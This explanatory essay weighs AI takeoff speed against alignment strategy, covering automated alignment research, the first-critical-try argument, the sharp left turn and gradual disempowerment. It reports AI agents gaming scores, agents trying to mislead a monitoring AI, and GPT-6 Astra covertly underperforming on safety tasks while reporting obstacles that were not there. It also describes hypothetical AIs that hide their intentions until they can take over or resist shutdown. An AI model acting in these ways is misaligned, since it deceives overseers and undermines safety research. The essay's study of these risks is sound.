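Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, with 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, and they shared results on a forum. Without separate starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than three times as much as the two researchers had. A fixed workflow also made them less effective.

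The comparison favours the agents because they put in far more hours than two people could in a week and were free to invent methods, while the people tuned old ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so their best method may partly fit quirks of the test.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports mixed results on new tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, which was still twice what the best human-tuned method recovered in coding. The second method the researchers tried recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

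The researchers then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's real training systems. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective, but the technical report says it had recovered 78% of the gap, so the method that recovered 97% may not have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the idea badly. They also accept that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

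The agents cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

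### Ten measurable failures

The experiment on ten common alignment failures, mentioned earlier, followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose failures that existing tests can measure. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a model with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

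An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agent could not have the model copy a better-behaved one, and the researchers rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

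The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and perfect behaviour, using the geometric mean over three to five tests. The geometric mean multiplies the results together before taking a root, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero. This pushed agents towards methods that changed behaviour generally.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to larger models.

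Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the ideas of six researchers closed 20% on average.

Most of that difference comes from comparing the agents' best result with the people's average result. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method for deception did only about 20% better than the best human proposal. The people also had one attempt each, while the agents could learn from around 150 scored attempts. The highest of that many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents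 find. They don't treat it as a direct comparison between agents and people.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is the closest any of these studies came to having a model align its successor. But Sonnet 5 was directly optimizing its score on the same kind of simulated audit that the researchers used for the comparison, and they measured only the ten faults, whereas Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others.

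The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight, the agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning. But Pachocki reports that newer models reveal less in their reasoning, so this is a weak reason to trust later models.

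### Judging which research is worth doing

Both studies gave the agents a goal and a score. Researchers also have to decide which problems deserve attention, and AI has done poorly at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research, asked ten safety researchers to rate them, and then tested whether models could tell which of two proposals a researcher had preferred.

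The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would agree on 77%. Every other model they tested did about as well as guessing. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between the best model and people is probably real.

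The models' mistakes suggest they weren't judging quality. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated confidence by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

People weren't very reliable either. Baig and colleagues found that before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 77%, but only on pairs where a confident researcher had rated one proposal much higher than the other. So the models failed on the easier cases, and the harder ones may have no agreed answer to train or test them with.

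After the April study, Anthropic suggested that agents might not need good judgment if they can try enough ideas cheaply. That may be true for problems where results can be scored. For other problems, running more experiments doesn't show which results matter.

### Trusting unproven AI to make AI safe

The plan looks circular. People want AI's help because they don't know how to make AI safe, but until they do, they can't be sure the AI helping them is safe. A misaligned AI could pass its faults on to its successors while reporting success.

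One answer is that people can check the results. A hidden test can show whether a training method reduces deception, regardless of who proposed the method, and checking a method usually takes less time than proposing one. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the AI agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. The work can also proceed in small steps. As Leike proposed in 2023, people need to trust the first automated researcher only enough to let it work on a slightly stronger one.

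Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute think this answer is too optimistic, even if no AI deliberately sabotages anything. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts may reasonably disagree. Reducing a deception score is a crisp task, but deciding whether a lower score means that a much stronger model will be honest is a fuzzy one, and people may get it systematically wrong.

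Someone eventually has to combine the evidence into a judgment about whether the next model is safe to use. Suppose ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 170,000. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance is 30%. Automated researchers that share the same weights and training are likely to share assumptions too, and could produce thousands of studies that look like independent confirmation.

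Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch than people's. If developers train AI to produce work that reviewers approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some will also be unlike human mistakes. For instance, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming.

Human researchers also make mistakes, which science usually corrects when later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues reply that in alignment the correction may come too late, since an overconfident assessment could lead a company to use a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. They think developers will have to train AI to do fuzzy work reliably, and Wen and colleagues hope that better weak-to-strong methods will help. But people judge fuzzy tasks badly, and they would have to judge them to find out whether the training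 had worked.

One model has already done worse work when the subject was safety. OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as capability research. Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements on the safety tasks and about 16% on the capability tasks, according to an OpenAI report quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. Astra also abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist, usually without any sign in its reasoning that it had decided to do so.

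This probably wasn't a deliberate attempt to undermine alignment research. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence that the behaviour was strategic. Safety researchers often ask models to attack or deceive other models, and he thought Astra might treat such tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing them openly. The behaviour harms the research either way. One project on sabotage by AI models was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model.

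They noticed because the work was going so badly. A model that did slightly worse work, or reached slightly too favourable conclusions, would be much harder to catch. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Checking therefore answers the circularity objection quite well for a single training method with a hidden test, but much less well for the decision to trust the next model.

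### Measurable problems may be solved first

Even honest and competent automated researchers could leave safety further behind capabilities, because progress on capabilities is usually easier to measure. A developer can train a model, test whether it writes better code and try again. Nobody can safely release a powerful model to see whether it does something catastrophic, so alignment researchers have to rely on indirect evidence.

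If automation made measurable work ten times as fast and left the rest unchanged, capability research would speed up about 5.3-fold if 90% of it were measurable, while safety research would speed up about 1.8-fold if half of it were. Capability research would then move almost three times as fast relative to safety research as before. These shares are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but capability research would pull ahead whenever a smaller share of safety research was measurable.

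Pachocki sees the same pattern in the models themselves, since current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. A company might therefore get an excellent automated engineer well before it gets an automated researcher with good judgment about safety.

Some important faults also take longer to appear. Chen and colleagues could try many ideas because each training run took half an hour. They expect that harder faults may show up only when agents work on a task for days. In the 18 days between generations of a six-month takeoff, an agent could run 864 half-hour experiments one after another, but only two that last a week. Other faults may have no test, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI to predict which faults a new model will have and which experiments are worth running.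 These predictions would help, but people would have to find out how far to trust them.

If agents can already search for training methods at $22 an hour, human researchers add more by inventing tests for faults that nobody can yet measure than by competing with the agents, so safety funding should now go toward such tests. Wen and colleagues come to a similar conclusion and expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck. This work is slow and partly ill-defined, so it is worth starting before a takeoff.

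### What the companies spend on safety

Once AI does much of the research, the number of safety staff matters less than how much computing power the automated researchers get. A company could keep its safety team the same size while giving nearly all its new chips to capability research. The most useful figure would be safety's share of research computing. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was roughly a commitment to such a share.

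The companies leave this figure out of their accounts of their safety work. *Hello World*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, mentions dedicated safety teams and describes safety as work shared by many others, but gives no numbers for staff or computing power. Anthropic published the cost of the April experiment, $18,000, which shows that such experiments can be cheap but not how many the company runs.

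Outside funding is easier to see. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which pays for independent research. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, this would buy 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's full-time work. The money is useful to a small field, but readers can tell little about OpenAI's priorities from it without knowing what the company spends on its own research.

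Even a published split would need careful reading, because a company could count work such as reinforcement learning from human feedback on either side. Useful figures would list computing power by project and show how much went to work that the company would not have done for commercial reasons alone. The evaluators now starting work inside the companies could check these figures.

Without these figures, outsiders have to rely partly on what departing staff say. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that two researchers left Anthropic within weeks of each other in late summer 2026. Jacob Coxon warned that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Joe Benton, of the safety team, said that AI companies were building machines much smarter than people while "underinvesting in safety". He planned to work on independent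 evaluations instead.

Only Benton's complaint was directly about resources. It deserves some weight, because a Joe Benton also co-wrote both the April study and *TASTE*, and someone who had worked on automating safety research would know what it lacked. But one person's view can't show how large the shortfall is, and people satisfied with a company's safety spending have less reason to resign and speak out. Leike made a similar complaint about OpenAI in 2024, when the company had at least promised a figure that people could hold it to.

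## The case that no speed is safe without a solution to alignment

Slowing AI down, releasing it in steps and automating safety research are ways to get more safety work done before superintelligence arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, doubt that any of them will be enough. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. A supplement on the book's website, *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, says that their concerns "do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow".

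Their best guess is that AI does cross sudden thresholds, but their argument doesn't depend on it. Sable, the AI that causes the catastrophe in the book's main story, isn't far beyond human ability. They also don't think alignment has to be perfect, because people who understood exactly what they were doing could design an AI with some tolerance for error. But an AI that behaves well 95% of the time today may do so for reasons that stop applying once it has more power.

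### The first attempt that counts

Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another of the book's supplements, he and Soares argue that testing can't remove this danger. Researchers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower people, but they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough. A failed test at that point would kill the people running it.

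Suppose someone wants to know whether a colleague, Bob, would abuse his power as dictator of a country, so they first make him mock dictator of a town. The townspeople are watching and can still deny him the real job. If Bob behaves well, it might be because he is decent or because he wants the job, and they can't tell which from the trial.

This problem remains even if AI improves slowly. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, but one that could hide everything might act. Suppose an AI wants something its developers wouldn't allow, and its chance of overpowering them rises from zero by one percentage point a month. If it decides to wait until the chance reaches 90%, it will behave perfectly for seven and a half years and then suddenly attack, even though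 its abilities have grown gradually. If the chance rises by one point a year, it will behave perfectly for 90 years, and the change will be just as sudden.

Developers could try to trick a weak AI into believing it can take over, and watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for a fake opportunity is different from one clever enough to recognise a real one. Developers could also try to read an AI's intentions from its internal workings, but they would need a theory of how its mind works, which they could have tested only on weaker minds. Having several superintelligences police one another would not avoid the problem either, because that arrangement would also have to work the first time.

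Engineers sometimes succeed on the first try because they understand what they are building, as with space probes that nobody can repair after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers lack that understanding. Even good theories can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for two centuries, but a spacecraft crew that relied on it near the speed of light would make serious errors. One of the few early signs of the theory's limits was a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any real regulator would have forbidden such a flight because of that discrepancy. They therefore want people to stop trying to build superintelligence, and they have little hope even for an international project to build it carefully.

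Extra time could still help if researchers used it to develop a better theory. According to a comment on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky believes that good theory would help a lot on the first critical try, but trial and error without theory would not. Nobody can say how long the theory would take; astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years before Einstein explained it.

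### The sharp left turn

The Bob example assumes that the AI already has bad intentions and hides them. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), describes how an AI that had seemed well aligned might develop them. He expects AI at some point to become able to master fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering. He thinks its good behaviour won't carry over to new situations as well as its abilities do. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

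His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than an overriding desire for descendants. At the time, these drives led to much the same result. People later used their general intelligence to reach the Moon, although evolution had never selected anyone for rocket engineering, and to invent contraception. Their abilities carried over to the modern world without their tendency to maximise descendants.

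Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games. The AI learns to follow instructions, to let its operators remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company decides that alignment is easy, but then the AI becomes much more general. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, but its training to accept shutdown fails, because an AI that has been switched off can't achieve its goals.

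Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that an AI can correct a false belief about chemistry when its experiments fail, but it can't discover by experiment that it has the wrong goal.

Soares expects the turn to be sudden, but he doesn't think it requires recursive self-improvement, since humans overtook other animals without redesigning their own brains. A story by Byrnes illustrates how the turn could also happen gradually. A designer called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and gives them a taste for sugar, which helps them eat well in Africa, where she tests them. She returns today to find ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress appetite. Most of the inventions that led there were small steps, but together they took people far outside the conditions Ev had tested. An AI that kept making discoveries could likewise end up far outside the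 conditions it was tested in. Byrnes expects this to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but suspects that people would waste the time.

Byrnes also presents the opposite view, taken from Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge, that an AI's alignment might carry over further than its abilities. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, someone who has no idea how to make a super-plague can still oppose making one. Similarly, an AI that had learned people's preferences might apply them to technologies that nobody has invented yet.

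Which view is right may depend on how closely people supervise the AI. Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years, but developers can check an AI every day and correct it. They lose this advantage as they hand research over to AI, which happens sooner in a fast takeoff. Speed therefore matters more to the sharp left turn than to the Bob example, in which more checking only produces more good behaviour.

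Another fair objection, from a reply under Soares's post, is that any successful way of aligning AI will exploit some difference between AI training and evolution, so the analogy alone can't show which methods will fail. Human evolution shows that behaviour can differ from what a training process rewarded, but it is a single case, and evolution had no foresight.

### Learning from one generation to the next

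Critics of the book mostly accept that there will be a first critical try, but they deny that people will come to it unprepared. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post that collects their replies, quotes Christiano, who accepts that developers must get alignment right on that try but thinks they can learn a great deal from failures before it.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, quoted in the same post, thinks the book skips the most important period, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. Each generation of AI could help to align the next, as in Leike's plan for Superalignment, so people wouldn't have to align a superintelligence by themselves.

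Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher, develops this reply in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. His version of the Bob example has many Bobs, each slightly more capable than the last. They begin as interns, then run teams, and later perhaps a town and a province. For disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to seem perfectly helpful until the last one took power. They would have to hide their intentions flawlessly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. He expects a series of increasingly large failures, and he thinks that if AI does end in disaster, it will be because people missed many chances to prevent it.

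Yudkowsky replied that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them". In other words, many small steps still lead to a system that could win if it attacked, and nobody can have tested alignment methods on such a system beforehand.

Another commenter on Barak's post makes the disagreement more precise by ranking AI systems by capability. Suppose misaligned systems can reliably hide their intentions at level 5 and above, and can take over at level 9 and above. Researchers can catch and study misaligned systems only up to level 5, but their methods have to work up to level 9. If takeover instead becomes possible at level 5 and reliable hiding only at level 9, people will see clumsy attempts first. An AI that expects its developers to replace it might also attack early, even with only a 10% chance of success, because it would have no chance after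 being replaced. If the attempt failed, people would have a clear warning.

Barak's reply is strongest if AI stays clumsy at deception for a long time and developers treat each failure as a reason to investigate further. They could instead train away only the faults that make a product unusable, which would leave the ones that are hardest to see. His reply also depends on takeoff speed in a way that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't. Barak expects AI to match a top hacker, then a top hacking team, then a leading state, with clear gaps between these stages. In a six-month takeoff, those gaps might last only weeks.

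### What would count as evidence

Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change his opponents' minds. One commenter suggested models that score close to zero on tests for failures such as lying in their reasoning or deleting a user's code, or a complete explanation of how the smallest version of GPT-2 works. Either would have made the commenter more hopeful, though probably not enough to change sides.

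Soares says that a real technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. He can also imagine AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't say in advance which. He doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence, because he would expect those before a sharp left turn too. He admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, and says he doesn't find this convenient. This is a serious weakness in his argument, similar to the one Christiano pointed out when he asked Yudkowsky for a better measure of takeoff.

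Developers could run a better test by taking a safety method designed for one generation of models and trying it, unchanged, several generations later on tasks that the first generation couldn't do. If such methods kept working, that would support Barak's side. It would be stronger support if one team secretly trained a model to have a bad goal and another team could still find the goal using tools developed on much weaker models. Yudkowsky and Soares would gain support if methods worked for several generations and then all failed at once when models acquired some new general ability.

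The evidence so far is mixed. The training methods that Anthropic's agents found carried over to larger models, which supports Barak's view. So does the attack on Hugging Face, a visible failure that came well before any AI could overpower people. But models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, and GPT-6 Astra's usually showed no sign of its poor work on safety tasks. That is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. None of these cases involved a model that could have taken over, so they are only indirect evidence of how such a model would behave.

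This evidence doesn't justify near-certainty on either side. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critic's post, calls an AI takeover plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 98%. If disaster requires five things to be true and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 59%. Even a much lower chance would still be a very strong reason not to build superintelligence.

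### How long a pause would have to last

In arguing for pacing, Amodei assumes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November, he added that the right choices could make the risks "very small", though he still opposed a pause. The blogger thezvi describes this as a belief that excellent operations and moderate caution are enough, and thinks Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if that belief is true.

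Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. A slowdown of many years would far outlast America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement.

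The group therefore wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. If they failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. The group wants to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know how to build it safely. Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful that anyone could recognise when it was safe.

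Amodei and the AI Futures Project may differ partly because they are aiming for different levels of risk. If the risk of catastrophe is 40% and each extra year of safety work halves it, two years would reduce it to 10%, but getting it below 1% would take six. This example assumes that safety work brings steady returns. If safety depends on a theory that nobody has found, two years might hardly reduce the risk at all.

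Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He likened Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop. After Anthropic adopted its 14-day waiting period, he changed the figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He calculates that if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, the waits would delay that loss by 84 days in total.

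By the same calculation, the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would add 12 to 18 months, with one wait for each of six model generations. That is close to the year or two he hopes for. It is an upper limit, because it assumes no progress happens during the waits. Häggström also suspects that six generations is too many.

The comparison doesn't by itself show that slowing down is useless, because a driver who slows down enough can see the edge in time to stop. Amodei believes that studying current models will help developers see where the danger lies, while Yudkowsky and Soares believe that developers can't see the most important part until they have gone over the edge.

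Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its rivals don't. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. Supporters call this policy SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander has argued against it, and thezvi and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have criticised Alexander's argument. If rivals are only a few months behind, stopping alone would gain little time directly, so much of its value would depend on whether it persuaded governments or other companies to act.

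Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, good results on weaker models could continue until the critical attempt, so the company might never see a reason to stop.

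## The case that a slow takeoff can be as dangerous

Amodei's promise covers dangers that Anthropic could find by studying its models. Some researchers fear a loss of control that such study wouldn't reveal, because it would happen gradually across society. People would hand work and decisions to AI, usually for good reasons, until they could no longer take them back. This could happen without any AI attacking anyone. A takeoff of ten or twenty years wouldn't prevent it and would leave plenty of time for it to happen.

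The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk "accumulative". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she contrasts it with the "decisive" catastrophe that most writing on AI risk describes, a single overwhelming event caused by a superintelligence. Accumulative harms are mostly familiar ones, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption. She argues that they could gradually weaken society until it passed a critical threshold and collapsed.

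### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because companies and governments depend on people's work. The paper suggests that it is easy to underestimate how much this dependence matters, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI takes over the work, the dependence ends, and deliberate steering becomes less effective too.

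In the United States, pay for work amounts to about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending to about 70%. If AI replaced most workers, they would lose the income that gives them influence as customers, unless governments redistributed far more than they do now.

People could also lose influence while getting richer. For example, people might direct 90% of an economy's spending and AI systems the other 10%, which they use to buy chips and energy for AI-run businesses. If people's spending grows by 5% a year and the AI systems' spending by 30%, people will spend twice as much after 15 years, but their share of spending will have fallen to 27%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

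Governments might change in a similar way. Rulers who live on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens because they depend on them less, and taxes on AI companies could have the same effect in any country. Automated armies and police would also remove the risk that soldiers and officers refuse orders. A cultural movement that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading its ideas without human followers.

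Competition makes these changes hard to refuse. *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture by an OpenAI employee speaking in a personal capacity, describes a company whose AI does the research, negotiates the contracts and allocates the money. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong reason to stop managing it. Those who refuse may lose their customers to a company whose managers have already stopped.

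Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI profits and shared them out, citizens would come to depend on the state for their income just as it stopped depending on their taxes. In a later post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit compares such remedies to a shell game. People who worry about the economy rely on the state to fix it, and people who worry about the state rely on culture, although all three are coming to depend less on people.

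### Getting what people can measure

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, but in *What failure looks like* (2019) he wrote that he would be scared even if people had several years to adapt. He expects AI to widen the gap between goals people can easily measure and goals they care about, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever raises the measured score.

Policing is one of his examples. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a month, and victims report 600 of them. If an AI system finds a way to prevent 100 crimes, reports fall by about 60. If it makes reporting so tedious that only 30% of victims do it, reports fall by 300, though no one is any safer. A city that judges the system by reported crime will end up with the second approach, because it reduces reports more.

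At first, people could correct the measure, perhaps by surveying victims. But as the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to help find the corrections, and would have to judge that AI by some measure too. Christiano thinks people may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because for a while they really would be getting richer.

Chatbots may already show a small version of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over personal decisions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training models on users' approval could therefore make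 the problem worse.

Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users who gave feedback may have changed. Sharma and colleagues' results support Christiano's claim that people can approve of things that may be bad for them. But the study mostly measured the potential for harm in single conversations, so its results provide little evidence about whether society is losing control.

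Christiano thinks a gradual failure could also end abruptly. Training favours systems that do well on tests, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to do well on them. Such systems might be useful for years while companies and armies came to rely on them. Then a war or a serious cyberattack might make several fail at once, and others might stop cooperating because people could no longer recover. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and nothing happens. This resembles Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that waits until it can win, except that there are many systems and people have given them their power.

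### Fifteen years of small steps

A sudden danger at least gives people an obvious moment to stop and check. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In a gradual handover to AI, officials would judge each step separately and might approve every one. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, says that each decision to delegate may make perfect sense, but that millions of them could leave no human "really deciding anything".

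Some governments are already delegating work to AI. In May 2026 the United Arab Emirates was preparing to move half of its government sectors and services to AI agents within two years, according to the Government of Dubai's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). The agents are meant to carry out tasks and make decisions independently. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* reports that the first four cover purchasing, tax audits, customer service and technical support.

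Now imagine a country that starts with similar work but moves much more slowly, handing over one area of government every three years.

| Year | Work handed to AI | How people could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tax audits and purchasing | Rehire the staff who have just left |
| 3 | Benefits and permits | Borrow experienced staff from other ministries |
| 6 | Drafting budgets and laws | Have ministers' advisers write them again |
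| 9 | Most court cases | Have senior judges hear them |
| 12 | Policing | Use the army until new officers finish training |
| 15 | Military command | Reinstate the previous commanders |

Each step saves money and follows a successful trial, and the government could reverse any of them soon after taking it. But most ways to reverse a step rely on people who will be gone once the government has taken the other steps. By year 15, many of the auditors have retired, and the other ministries have no experienced staff to lend. Judges would have to apply laws that AI has been drafting for nine years. The army can't replace the police without the AI that commands it. If the country can train people for one area every three years, it will need 18 years to take back all six, and AI will run the remaining areas in the meantime.

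Ministers would still sign every decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. By that definition, the country could let AI make most of its decisions without permanent harm, as long as it kept a way to take control back. It could keep trained staff in every area and regularly practise governing without AI. Because this would use up some of the savings, a later government might cut it, and the cut would look like another small step.

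Boudreaux suggests tracking trends such as how often people override an AI's recommendations and how much time they have to decide. He also warns that AI might gain control by choosing which options people see, even without making the final decision. In that case, officials could reject half of its recommendations and still never consider an option it had left out.

Amodei has tried to separate acceptable from unacceptable delegation. In November 2026, after Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI, he called turning over governance "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI do specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. But officials could describe every row of the table as a specific task. The distinction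 would help more if a country wrote it into law before it began delegating, for instance by forbidding AI to decide court cases.

### More developers with dangerous systems

A slower takeoff also gives more developers time to build dangerous AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw some advantages in this, since the failure of any one system would matter less. But every additional developer can have an accident or let criminals use its models. If each has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the risk is about 3% for three developers over one year and about 87% for 20 developers over ten years. This calculation assumes that nobody uses the extra years to learn from near misses or build better defences, though these are the main reasons for wanting them.

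Misuse becomes harder to prevent once anyone can download a dangerous model. Open models are only a few months behind closed ones, so the public would get most of the models developed during a long takeoff before it ended, but only the earliest ones if the takeoff were short. A longer takeoff would also give defenders access to those models and more time to prepare.

Even a well-aligned AI might not stop another developer from building a dangerous one, for example if its makers had taught it to respect people's independence. Its owners might also change its goals later and make it less safe.

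A larger number of developers would also find it harder to agree to slow down, as Altman argued in 2023. But having fewer developers would leave each with more power, and the companies disagree about which is worse. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), they are divided over whether safety comes from "spreading powerful AI or containing it".

### When a short lead is decisive

Having many developers doesn't guarantee that power stays divided among them. In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one company or country could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff. He thought a 30-year lead in technology would probably have been enough to take over the world at some points since the Industrial Revolution. If progress during takeoff were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, a lead of four months to three years, which technology companies often have,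 might be enough.

Kokotajlo later identified a serious mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). When everyone invents faster, a leader needs more secret ideas to stay the same length of time ahead. Suppose rivals discover 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, which is a three-year lead. If rivals start to discover 1,000 a year, those 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead, and it needs 3,000 to stay three years ahead. At the old speed, 3,000 ideas would have been a 30-year lead, so faster progress alone hasn't brought the leader any closer to a decisive advantage.

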